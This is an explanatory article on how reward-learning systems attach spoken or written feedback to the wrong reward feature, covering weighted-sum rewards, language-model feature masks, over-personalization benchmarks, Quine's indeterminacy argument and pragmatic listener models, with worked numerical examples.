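# When language feedback is attached to the wrong reward feature

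## How an utterance becomes a change in reward weights

Reward learning is a family of methods in which a program, the learner, infers what a person wants and stores it as a reward function, a rule that scores every possible behaviour. The learner then picks the behaviour with the highest score. Some learners infer the reward function from demonstrations, in which a person performs the task, or from physical corrections, such as a push on a robot's arm. Others also use ordinary comments. A comment like "stay away from that" is only useful once the learner has worked out what "that" refers to. Deciding which features, objects or actions an utterance is about is called grounding. A learner that grounds the comment wrongly changes its estimate of something the speaker did not mean, and it carries the mistake into later situations.

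The usual reward function in this work is a weighted sum:

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … 

Each φ is a reward feature, a measurable property of the behaviour or the situation. Each w is a reward weight, the number for how much that feature counts and in which direction. Take a robot that carries coffee past a laptop, a table and a person, and suppose it can choose between two routes (the numbers are invented):

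| | Distance to laptop | Height above table | Distance to person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.2 m | 0.1 m | 0.5 m |
| Route B | 0.6 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |

The owner worries about the laptop, mildly prefers the cup low over the table, and does not mind how near the robot comes to people. These preferences correspond to weights of +2 on distance from the laptop, −1 on cup height and 0 on distance from people. Route A scores 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3 and route B scores 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9, so the robot takes route B, which stays farther from the laptop. If the +2 moves from the laptop column to the person column, the preference keeps its strength and sign but applies to the wrong feature. Route A then scores 0.9 and route B scores 0.3, so the robot carries the coffee past the laptop at a distance of 20 centimetres.

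*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) simulates almost exactly this scene. A robot arm delivers a mug of coffee, and the simulated person's preferences depend on five features: distance from the table, the laptop, the human and the human's face, and the orientation of the mug. Each feature has a weight of +1, −1 or 0, which gives 242 distinct preferences, excluding the all-zero case. A single demonstration rarely identifies one of them. Someone who guides the arm in a curve around the laptop may want distance from the laptop, closeness to the human, both, or just a curved path. Adding language is appealing because a speaker can name the laptop.

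The weighted sum is also used outside robotics, to train language models. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) uses one with 89 rubric scores as features, though there the researchers adjust the weights by hand.

### Sentiment and target

*Learning Rewards From Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2021) gave the approach its basic form. Most earlier systems asked for one kind of input, such as commands. In this one, a human teacher watched the learner act and could then type anything, and the learner had to turn the message into new reward weights before its next attempt.

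The method comes from the analysis of customer reviews, where "the battery is dreadful" breaks down into a feeling (bad) and the thing the feeling is about (the battery). Sumers and colleagues split each message the same way. One part is the sentiment, a single number, positive for approval and negative for disapproval. The other is the target, a list f with one entry per reward feature, which records how far the message concerns each of them. They then assume that

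sentiment = f·w + noise.

The teacher's sentiment, meaning how pleased the teacher sounds, equals the total weight on the features the teacher is talking about, plus random error. The learner has the sentiment and the features, f, and estimates the weights, w, by Bayesian linear regression. It starts with a broad guess about every weight and narrows that guess with each message. The method is similar to inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that makes sense of a person's behaviour, but it uses what the person says instead.

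Everything now depends on f. Three rules fill it in, one for each form that a message can take:

| Form of message | Example from the game, with its sentiment | What goes into f |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or criticism ("evaluative") | "Keep it up excellent", +17 | All the features of what the learner just did, as counts |
| "You should have…" ("imperative") | "Top left would have been better", +17 | The features of the action the teacher names, as counts |
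| Description ("descriptive") | "I think Yellow is bad", −16 | Only the features the teacher names |

In the coffee scene, "nice work" after route B would refer to the laptop, the table and the person together, so the learner would spread the compliment over several weights. "You should have gone behind the chair" would refer to the features of the route behind the chair, so the learner would have to find that route and measure its features before filling in f. Only "I don't want drinks near my laptop" would refer directly to the laptop.

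Feedback gets attached to the wrong feature during the grounding step, when the learner chooses the rule and fills in f. The learner can mistake the form of the message, or identify the form correctly but match the words to the wrong corner, colour or object.

The first version of the program split messages at punctuation marks and processed each piece separately. It scored sentiment from −1 to 1 using VADER, an off-the-shelf tool built for social media, and multiplied the score by 30. A small classifier, trained on 685 labelled utterances from pilot games, identified the form. Its weighted F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, was 0.86. The program used word lists for the remaining step, treating "magenta", "purple" and "violet" as names for the same colour.

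### One message, worked through

The experiment used a game in which a robot collects coloured shapes. There are three colours and three shapes, so there are nine kinds of object and nine weights to learn. For example, the teacher might type "pink circles are good".

The message is a description, so f has a 1 for pink circles and a 0 for the other eight kinds. This example uses +13 for the sentiment, the score a very similar message about light-blue squares received in the real game. Before the first message, the learner's prior for each weight has mean 0 and variance 25, a standard deviation of 5. This puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and +10, the range of object values players had seen. The regression noise has variance 0.5.

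The regression moves the weight part of the way from the old guess to the observed sentiment, and the size of the step depends on how uncertain the old guess was:

- step size = 25 / (25 + 0.5) = 0.98
- new weight for pink circles = 0 + 0.98 × (13 − 0) = 12.7
- new variance = 25 × 0.5 / 25.5 = 0.49, a standard deviation of 0.7

The other eight weights stay at 0, because their entries in f are 0.

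A single four-word message has removed almost all uncertainty about the weight. The new estimate of 12.7 is higher than 10, the most that any object was worth, presumably because the researchers picked the multiplier of 30 by searching over settings and not to match the scale of the points. More important for grounding, the equation doesn't allow for the possibility that f is wrong. Its noise term only covers a teacher who sounds a bit more or less pleased than the weights justify. The classifier makes mistakes, but once it has chosen, the update treats the choice as certain. If the word list had matched some other kind of object, that kind would have received the same 12.7 with the same small standard deviation.

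### The game and its scores

Sumers and colleagues first had people play both teacher and learner, with 208 participants in 104 pairs. In each episode, the learner had eight seconds to steer the robot among 20 objects, five in each corner of the screen, which was enough time to reach one corner. Only the teacher could see what the objects were worth, and afterwards the teacher had unlimited time to send chat messages. The objects' values followed one of 36 arrangements in which colour determined whether an object was good or bad and shape determined by how much, so the teacher had something systematic to convey.

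Ten episodes per pair gave 1,040 messages, apparently counting each episode's chat as one message. Praise or criticism appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptions in 34%, and imperatives ("you should have" comments) in only 6%. The shares total more than 100% because teachers mixed forms. They are also estimates, because they come from the same imperfect classifier. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and shift to praise as their partner improved. Imperatives were probably rare because, in this task, spelling out the best set of objects to collect takes more words than saying which colours are good.

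The researchers then recruited 148 new teachers and paired each with one of three artificial learners. The literal learner is the one described so far. The pragmatic learner adds two assumptions about how people talk. It treats a message with no detectable sentiment, such as "top left", as mild approval (+15), and after every message it lowers the weights of features the teacher didn't mention. The third learner is a small neural network that maps the words and the last episode's feature counts directly to nine weights, with no separate grounding step. The researchers trained it on 388 of the human games, in copies with the colours and shapes swapped. It handled most messages sensibly but failed on negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

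A score of 100 in the table below would mean the best possible result on every level. The figures come from the published version of *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*. "Replayed" means that the learner received old messages from the human games, so no teacher could react to what it did.

| Learner | Teachers (live) | Live score | Replayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 46 | 34.7 | 30.6 |
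| Pragmatic | 47 | 42.8 | 38.2 |
| Neural | 55 | 35.0 | 25.3 |
| Human | 104 | 44.3 | – |

The pragmatic learner came close to the human score and beat the literal learner by an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). The literal and neural learners did not differ significantly. The comparison with humans is not quite fair, because the human learners saw their points after every episode and could work out part of the answer without the teacher's help.

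These scores are fairly weak evidence of how the method would do in a kitchen, because the game made grounding about as easy as it can be. The colours and shapes had common names, every "you should have" comment referred to one of four corners, and each thing a teacher might care about had its own weight. The literal and pragmatic learners also shared one classifier and one set of word lists, so the 7.8-point gap between them came from assumptions about what speakers leave unsaid, not from better matching of words to features.

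### From word lists to feature masks

Nobody can write a word list for every object in a house or on a road. By 2025 researchers were using large language models for the grounding step, which need no word list and no training for the particular task. The model typically returns a feature mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which features the utterance concerns. The mask serves the same purpose as f in a description.

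Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, built the clearest example. A driver in a simulated semi-autonomous car turns the wheel and says something like "stay away from the cones". The system then queries GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, twice. Both prompts contain the driver's words and the amount by which the steering correction changed each of six features (speed, lane position, staying on the road, and distance to cones, cars and puddles). The first query returns the mask. The second returns, for every feature, a proposed change in its weight and a confidence between 0 and 1. A formula then combines these with the steering correction:

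change in weight = (v × steering change + proposed change) / (p × v + 1)

Here v is the uncertainty about the language, large when confidence is low. The mask enters through p, the resistance of the weight to any change: about 1 for a feature inside the mask and about a million for a feature outside it. Suppose the steering correction raised the cone feature by 0.6 and the model proposes +3 for the cone weight. With constants of the size that Abi Nader and colleagues use, the results are:

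| Cones in the mask? | Confidence | Change in cone weight |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | +2.97 |
| Yes | 0.2 | +0.74 |
| No | 0.9 | +0.0002 |

The words determine the change in weights when confidence is high, and the steering correction supplies most of it when confidence is low. Unlike the 2021 regression, this update therefore allows for doubt about what the speaker meant, but only for features inside the mask. If the first query leaves the cones out, neither a confident proposal from the second query nor the driver's swerve can change the cone weight. The system also caps the proposed change at five times the steering change, so words alone cannot change the weight of a feature that the driver's correction did not change.

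In Hwang and colleagues' mug-carrying task, the mask covers 19 numbers for the positions and rotations of the arm, the objects and the human, rather than the five named features. The reward is a neural network, and training penalises it when random noise in an entry that the mask marks as irrelevant changes its output. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses language only to choose the features and learns the weights from demonstrations. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" its language model adds a laptop feature, broadens it to all electronics, and masks out a bowl that no longer matters. Because language doesn't set the weights, the system loses the information about degree in a remark such as "stay even further away from the laptop".

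Language models have not solved grounding. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of systems that learn from language, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) find the same bottleneck wherever language has to define a task. They call it the grounding gap and warn that more detailed wording does not necessarily close it. Closing it depends on how precisely the words map onto the parts of the task.

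*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) describes a driving system that uses no mask. A language model turns a passenger's remark, such as "I am feeling dizzy", directly into a complete new set of whole-number weights for the car's planner, so the only sign of which features the remark concerns is which weights change. The passenger reads a plain-language description of the new driving style, and the car applies the weights only after the passenger confirms it. This catches a misreading if the description reflects it. But the passenger never sees the weights, so a description that sounds right can still accompany a change to the wrong weight.

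## What counts as attaching feedback to the wrong feature

Suppose the owner of the coffee robot says "keep the mug away from the laptop and my face". Both distances are among the five reward features in Hwang and colleagues' mug task, so these two features form the intended set, I. The learner then selects which features to update, and these form the recovered set, G. Misgrounding is any difference between the two sets (G ≠ I). A feature mask is G written as zeros and ones, so we can check for misgrounding by looking for entries where the learner's mask differs from the correct one.

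The sets can differ in three ways:

- Substitution: G lacks an intended feature and contains an unintended one.
- Over-inclusion: G contains every intended feature and at least one more.
- Omission: G contains nothing unintended but lacks at least one intended feature.

Every mismatch falls under exactly one of these. Precision drops when G has extra features, and recall drops when it lacks intended ones. The table shows each as a change in weights, where +1 on a distance means the robot should stay farther away. The last two rows show a different kind of error.

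| What the learner does | Distance to table | Distance to laptop | Distance to face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the sentence | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Substitution: reads "laptop" as the table | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Over-inclusion: adds the table | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Omission: drops the face | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong sign | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong size | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

If only the sign or size is wrong, the learner has found the right features but misjudged the speaker's attitude to them. The method of Sumers and colleagues separates this error from attaching feedback to the wrong features, because it takes the sign and size from the sentiment and the features from the target list f. For example, the estimate of 12.7 for pink circles was too high but concerned the right kind of object. Better sentiment scoring would fix that estimate, but it wouldn't help a learner that had attached the message to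 blue squares.

### The right feature in the wrong circumstances

A weight in the basic reward function applies in every context, but many requests are meant for only some contexts. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A language model that then also drops emojis from messages to friends has the right feature and the right sign, but it applies the penalty where the speaker didn't want it.

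Stephan and colleagues assembled 100 pieces of feedback, each applying only in some contexts, and tried several ways of making Mistral-7B, a small open model, follow them. Some test prompts resembled cases where the feedback applied but fell outside its scope. For example, one piece of feedback asked for code alone in answers to Python coding questions, and one such prompt asked about C++ libraries. The first score below is the gain in compliance where the feedback applies (1 is best), and the second is the change in behaviour where it doesn't (0 is best).

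| Method | Where it applies | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt, with an instruction to apply it selectively | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Preference training on valid cases only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

In C3PO, the researchers' own method, GPT-4 writes prompts where the feedback applies and lookalike prompts where it doesn't. The small model then learns to prefer revised answers on the valid prompts and to reproduce its original answers on the lookalikes and on unrelated prompts. This removes most of the spillover but also reduces compliance somewhat.

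Much stronger models still make this error. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a user's stored preferences, such as a humorous tone, and had them write to formal recipients such as a tax official. Gemini 3 Pro applied 86% of the preferences it should have suppressed, and GPT-5.2 applied 41%. Prompting the models to be selective cut these rates to 13% and 22%, and only slightly reduced how often they applied the preferences that did belong.

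*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. The preference and the request are the same in both situations, but only one situation calls for using the preference. The models answered both situations suitably in 4% to 18% of the scored pairs, and used the preference in both in 71% to 92%. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and visiting another shop later. The criterion is demanding because even implicit reliance on the preference counts as using it. A language model judged the answers.

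At least in the models that Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) tested in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, the error arises after the system has found the right feature, so ignorance of the circumstances doesn't seem to be the main cause. When they asked Gemma-4-31B only whether each preference applied, it rejected 99% of the unsuitable ones in Yoon and colleagues' benchmark. When it had to write the message, the unsuitable preferences scored 9.4 out of 10 for how strongly they showed. Jang and colleagues then had models state a decision before answering. In most settings, the models followed a wrong decision more often than they ignored a right one. Just telling the models that an answer would be required shifted their decisions towards "apply", and subtracting a constant from the decision score reduced the problem.

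The border with misgrounding depends on the learner's list of features. If the list has a separate entry for emojis in emails to the boss, then attaching the request to emojis in general is a substitution. If the list has only "emojis", the problem is the list itself, because no single weight can express the request.

Similarly, if a robot has no laptop feature, no choice of G can equal I. If the robot changes no weights, the error is a missing feature, and interpreting the sentence better would not have helped. The remedy is feature editing, which changes the list of features. But if the robot raises the weight on distance to the table because that is the closest match it can measure, it has also made a substitution.

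### Praise, mixed motives and broad words

"Good job" names no feature. Sumers and colleagues assume that it concerns everything in the learner's last attempt. Suppose the robot has just collected two pink circles worth 9 points each and one blue square worth −1, and the teacher's praise has a sentiment of +17, exactly the total. With the prior and noise of the earlier worked example, the regression shares out the credit in proportion to the counts:

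- pink circles: 25 × 2 × 17 / (25 × 5 + 0.5) = 6.8
- blue squares: 25 × 1 × 17 / (25 × 5 + 0.5) = 3.4

The weight for blue squares now has the wrong sign, but the grounding was right, because the teacher did mean the whole attempt. The split also remains uncertain. The standard deviation for blue squares is 4.5, so a later complaint about them can easily lower the estimate, whereas a misgrounded description leaves a wrong weight with a standard deviation of 0.7.

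The verdict changes if the teacher was pleased about only one thing, such as the pink circles. In that case I contains only pink circles while G also contains blue squares, which is over-inclusion. The teacher types the same two words in both cases, so a researcher can't tell from a transcript alone how often a learner misgrounds praise, and needs an independent record of what the teacher meant.

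Speakers can also be wrong about what pleases them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews evidence that people who rate one property of an AI's answer also reward others. For example, they judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. Someone who says "very accurate" because an answer is assertive still means accuracy, so accuracy is the correct feature, and the speaker has only overestimated how accurate the answer is. Attaching the comment to assertiveness might predict the next rating better, but it would be misgrounding. The definition doesn't cover speakers who have nothing particular in mind ("hm, not bad"), because there is no intended set of features to compare with. An experimenter can leave such comments out or accept several interpretations as correct, and either choice will affect the error rate.

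Broad meanings cause more trouble in practice. A person who says "don't spill coffee on my laptop" probably wants the phone spared too. If so, the intended feature is distance to electronics, and a learner that recovers distance to the laptop has made a forgivable substitution. It is often impossible to tell from the sentence how far to broaden the word. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses the correction "Don't burn yourself on the stove" in seven test scenarios, each with its own expected result. Two of them start from the same features (goal, stove and fridge), but the expected result keeps the stove feature unchanged in one and widens it to all heat sources in the other, presumably because the scenes or the simulated preferences differ. Judged against these expected results, GPT-4o made errors in 6 of 105 trials when widening features, 9 of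 105 when adding them and 4 of 105 when masking them.

Language models can also interpret a preference too narrowly. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested whether models extend a preference to new cases that share its reasons, and found that they tend not to do so without prompting. A reminder prompt helped. With it, several models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored higher on the extended preferences than they had on the original ones without it.

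### Two features that have always coincided

Now suppose the laptop has always stood on a small table, so the two distances have been equal on every route so far. A learner can put +2 on the laptop, +2 on the table or +1 on each, and any given route gets the same score under all three. If the owner meant the laptop and the learner chose the table, was that a mistake?

In *Word and Object*, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1960) made the best-known argument that there may be nothing to be mistaken about. He imagines a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might apply to brief stages of a rabbit's life, or to rabbit parts that are still attached. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of one. The linguist could ask whether this is the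 same gavagai as that, but would first have to translate "the same", and translating it as "stages of the same animal" would keep the rival reading consistent. Quine concludes that incompatible translation schemes can fit everything the speakers say and would say, and that the choice between them is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about". Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, restates the basis of the argument, which is that changing what "rabbit" refers to in these ways has no significant effect on which sentences are true.

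Applied to feedback, the argument has three premises:

1. What a speaker means has to show in what the speaker says and does, or would say and do.
2. The readings "laptop" and "table" fit all of that equally well.
3. If two readings fit all of it equally well, nothing makes one of them wrong.

It follows that the learner made no mistake.

The weak point is premise 2. The two readings fit everything that has happened so far, which is much less than everything the owner would say and do. Move the laptop to the sofa and compare two routes:

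| | Distance to laptop | Distance to table | Score with +2 on laptop | Score with +2 on table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the sofa | 0.2 m | 0.9 m | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Past the table | 0.7 m | 0.3 m | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The learner that chose the table now carries the coffee past the sofa, and the owner objects. The owner would have objected to that route last week too, if asked, so the table reading was already wrong then. This reply relies only on dispositions to speak and act, which Quine accepts as evidence, and not on hidden ideas in the owner's mind. *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, a set of university notes, distinguishes underdetermination, where there is a fact but too little evidence to find it, from indeterminacy, where there is no fact. The laptop and the table are a case of underdetermination.

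Work on inverse reinforcement learning makes nearly the same distinction. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate experimental unidentifiability, which observations in new environments can remove, from representational unidentifiability, which nothing can remove. They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, gives an equivalent function. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states create the same incentives.

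The experimental part can shrink quickly. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proves that a learner free to choose its tasks can approximate the reward by binary search, using a number of demonstrations that grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing behaviour in two suitable environments is typically enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that a learner can act well in unknown environments without fully identifying the reward. These proofs concern demonstrations by people who act optimally or nearly so, and the owner of a coffee robot may not act that well. They still establish that the readings can agree so far without agreeing everywhere.

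When two readings agree everywhere, Amin and colleagues regard the remaining difference as "merely representational and of no real consequence". Distance to the laptop in metres and in centimetres is one such pair, once the weights are rescaled to match. Distance to the laptop and distance to its nearest attached part is another. The definition of misgrounding should treat the members of such a pair as the same feature.

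The case is harder to judge if the laptop is bolted to the table. The distances to the two will always match, so no route can reveal which one the learner chose, but the next comment still can. If the owner says "don't worry about the table", a learner with +2 on the table sets that weight to zero and starts to carry coffee right past the laptop, while a learner with +2 on the laptop changes nothing. To always behave like a learner with the ordinary reading, the first learner would have to swap "table" and "laptop" in every later comment as well, and the laptop would have to stay bolted down. Quine's conclusion is plausible for a learner that did this consistently, and it would be odd to count its reading as an error.

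## Feedback that does not name the object it is about

Suppose the coffee robot swings its arm across the table and its owner says "stay away." The owner hasn't said what the robot should stay away from, and could mean the laptop, the table or the person. The thing a word or phrase refers to is its referent, and an utterance with several possible referents is referentially ambiguous. A learner can understand every word of such a comment and still attach it to the wrong feature.

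Speakers leave out different things, and what they leave out determines what the learner has to guess:

| Comment | What is missing | What the learner must guess |
|---|---|---|
| "Stay away" | The object | The feature |
| "Table" | The relation (close or far) | The sign of the weight |
| "Not so close to that" | The object, behind a pronoun | The feature |
| "Mind the phone", with two phones on the table | Which phone | The feature |

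Only a wrong guess about the feature is misgrounding.

### Literal and pragmatic listeners

The Rational Speech Act model, from Frank and Goodman's *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), is the best-known mathematical account of how listeners work out which object a speaker means. Frank and Goodman showed people three objects that varied in colour, shape or texture, and asked one group to bet on which object a speaker meant by a single word such as "blue". In the model, the listener considers why the speaker chose that word over others that would have fitted.

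The same game applies to the coffee table. Suppose it holds a silver laptop, a silver phone and a black phone, and the owner says "stay away from the silver one". To keep the calculation short, assume the owner can use only four words: "silver", "black", "laptop" and "phone".

A literal listener considers only the word's meaning. "Silver" fits two objects, so the listener splits its belief equally between them.

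A pragmatic listener works out how likely the speaker was to say "silver" in each case. In Frank and Goodman's derivation, speakers prefer specific words, and the chance of choosing a word is proportional to 1 divided by the number of objects it fits:

- If the owner means the laptop, "silver" counts for 1/2 and "laptop", which fits only one object, counts for 1. The chance of "silver" is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3.
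- If the owner means the silver phone, "silver" and "phone" each count for 1/2. The chance of "silver" is 1/2.
- The belief in the silver phone is therefore (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6.

The owner didn't use the word that would have better described the laptop, so the belief shifts a little towards the phone. A robot that then raises the weight on distance to the silver phone will be wrong four times in ten, even if the model of the owner is perfectly accurate.

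The full model also includes a prior, the probability of each referent before anyone has spoken. Frank and Goodman measured it by telling another group that the speaker had used an unknown word, and asking them to bet anyway. The objects that stood out attracted more money. If the laptop stands out twice as much as either phone, the result of the example reverses:

| Listener | Silver laptop | Silver phone | Black phone |
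|---|---|---|---|
| Literal, equal priors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pragmatic, equal priors | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Literal, laptop twice as salient | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Pragmatic, laptop twice as salient | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 |

The model's predictions correlated with the listeners' bets at 0.99, and at 0.87 without the cases where the word ruled an object in or out completely. This is weaker evidence for pragmatic reasoning than it looks, because such reasoning singles out an object in only about 17% of the original items, as Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues note in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (2021). In their three new experiments, a model of a literal listener with the same prior fitted people's choices as well as the pragmatic model did. They also discuss an earlier replication in which listeners saw a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. When listeners heard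 "green", 64% chose the green circle, as the pragmatic account predicts. The account predicts the same choice for "circle", but 65% chose the blue circle, which was by far the most eye-catching object.

This objection matters less for a robot than for psychology, because the robot needs a correct model of how people speak but doesn't need to listen as people do. In both studies, the people who played the speaker preferred informative words.

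Some evidence from reward learning supports using the pragmatic model. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), 99 people advised simulated tourists on which mushrooms to pick, choosing 2,772 messages from menus. A literal learner earned an average of 0.79 on later choices, while a pragmatic learner that also inferred how far ahead the adviser was planning earned 0.94. Two pragmatic learners that made a fixed assumption about the planning earned 0.83 and 0.91, so a wrong model of the speaker reduced the gain. However, both sides knew the meaning of every message in advance, so the learner never had to work out what a word referred to.

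Pronouns are a harder case. If the owner's vocabulary also includes "that", which fits all three objects, the same calculation after "stay away from that" gives the silver phone 41% and the other two objects 30% each, hardly better than no information. People say "that" anyway because it is short. The model can represent this with a penalty for each utterance, a refinement described in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016). A speaker who uses the short word is counting on the listener to identify the object from something else, such as a glance, a pointing finger or whatever the robot has just done.

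### Filling the gap from a demonstration

Hwang and colleagues use the demonstration to fill in what the command leaves out. They give GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) a description of the scene, the person's command, the path of the demonstration, and the shortest path between the same start and end points. Each path is represented by 19 numbers at each of 21 moments. They prompt the model to identify how the demonstration differs from the shortest path relative to each object, and to complete the command so that it explains the difference.

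Suppose someone says "stay away" and the two paths look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Shortest path | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to laptop | 0.10 m | 0.35 m |
| Closest distance to person | 0.50 m | 0.48 m |
| Height above table | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |

Only the distance to the laptop has grown, so the completed command is "stay away from the laptop". This resembles the pragmatic listener's reasoning, in that the person passed up an easier option, presumably for a reason. But if the detour had also taken the arm 20 centimetres farther from the person, "stay away from the laptop" and "stay away from the person" would both explain it, and the comparison would not show which was meant.

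Under the prompt's rules for such cases, the model must keep the original wording, use each object at most once, and return one or two commands. The prompt also explains that the researchers measure distance to the table vertically and distance to the laptop horizontally. If the arm passes high above the table and straight over the laptop, the right completion is therefore "stay away from the table". When the model returns two commands, each becomes a separate training example with the same demonstration. GPT-4o then turns each command into a mask.

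Hwang and colleagues tested this with six simulated preferences, each for staying close to or far from either the table, the laptop or the human. They didn't combine features because a command that leaves out several objects or relations at once would sound unnatural. For each preference, they generated commands without the object ("Stay close") and commands without the relation ("Table"), and paired them with ten demonstrations. This gives 120 pairs of a command and a demonstration if each combination occurred once. They ran the full set five times because the model's answers vary.

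On average, GPT-5 recovered the intended command in 76.4% of cases. Random guessing would pick the right object one time in three and the right relation one time in two, or about 42% overall, so the model clearly inferred something from the paths. It is less clear how much it inferred about objects, for two reasons.

The scoring was generous because an answer counted as correct if any of its commands matched the intended one. The model returned an average of 1.12 commands per query, so about 12% of its answers contained two. Since only one feature mattered, at least one command in each of those answers was wrong. The share of answers containing only the right command is therefore between 64% and 76%.

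A bigger problem is that the 76.4% figure combines cases where the feedback omits the object with cases where it omits the relation. A missing relation leaves only the sign open, so a model that reads the named object correctly cannot misground the feedback in those cases. If the two kinds of omission were equally common and GPT-5 filled in every missing relation correctly, it found the missing object in only 53% of cases. If it got some relations wrong, the figure for objects would be higher, so the 76.4% is compatible with quite different rates of misgrounding.

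### What the mask scores measure

Hwang and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's masks with the correct ones. Precision is the share of entries GPT-4o marked that are in the correct mask, recall is the share of entries in the correct mask that GPT-4o marked, and F1 combines the two.

| Command | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Completed by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
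| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

Completing the commands closed about half the F1 gap between ambiguous and clear commands. All of the improvement came from precision, while recall fell slightly, by about one standard error.

It is tempting to read a precision of 0.531 as "the learner chose the wrong feature almost half the time", but the entries in these masks are positions and rotations, not reward features. The position of the arm matters for every distance, so a mask for the wrong object can still earn partial credit. Suppose the owner means the laptop and the correct mask has four entries, the horizontal coordinates of the arm and of the laptop. Some possible answers to "stay away" would score as follows:

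| What the model marks | Entries marked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm and laptop | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Arm, laptop, person and table | 8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Arm and person | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mask for the person misses the intended feature completely but still scores 0.5. The measured scores for ambiguous commands look much more like the middle row. When a command names no object, GPT-4o seems to have marked most of the candidates instead of substituting a wrong feature for the right one. Over-inclusion is probably the safer error, because the mask only determines what the reward model ignores. The model can still learn from the demonstrations that the table doesn't matter, but a mask that leaves out the laptop trains it to ignore the laptop.

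Precision was only 0.789 even for clear commands, so roughly one in five marked entries was unnecessary when the speaker had left nothing out. Some of these extra entries may be harmless, such as the height of the arm in a command about horizontal distance. Others may belong to another object, and the score does not separate the two kinds. Either way, ambiguity explains only part of the errors in the other two rows.

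The completed commands led to better rewards. The researchers trained three kinds of learner and counted how often each picked the better of two trajectories. Completed commands helped all three on preferences the learners had not seen in training. Masked IRL with completed commands scored 21.4% higher than a learner that had the ambiguous commands and no masks, but that comparison changes both the commands and the masks. It also slightly overstates how well the method would work in use, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of GPT-5's five rounds, and a robot would have only one.

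### When to ask

The robot could also just ask, "away from what?" Hwang and colleagues themselves suggest feedback from the user as a way to improve the masks. Asking makes sense when

(error rate when guessing − error rate after asking) × cost of a wrong attachment > cost of the question.

If the robot asked after every comment, people would soon stop commenting, so it needs some sign of when its guess is poor. Asking only when the language model offers more than one completion would have worked badly in Hwang and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5 missed the intended command in 23.6% of cases and offered two completions in only about 12%. So in at least 11.6% of cases it gave a single wrong completion, and the robot would not have asked.

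Earlier robots used more careful tests to decide when to ask. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, describe KnowNo, a planner that Ren and colleagues published in 2023. KnowNo uses a language model to propose several actions and rate how likely each one is. It then applies conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing a set of options that contains the right one with a given probability, say 90%. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks. When the model's ratings are less certain, the sets are larger and the robot asks more often. CLARA, a related system, uses a language model to separate clear commands from ambiguous or impossible ones, and asks about the ambiguous ones. *Take That for Me* (2025) builds on CLARA to handle commands with a bare "that".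 The robot first tries to identify the object from context, and asks only if this fails.

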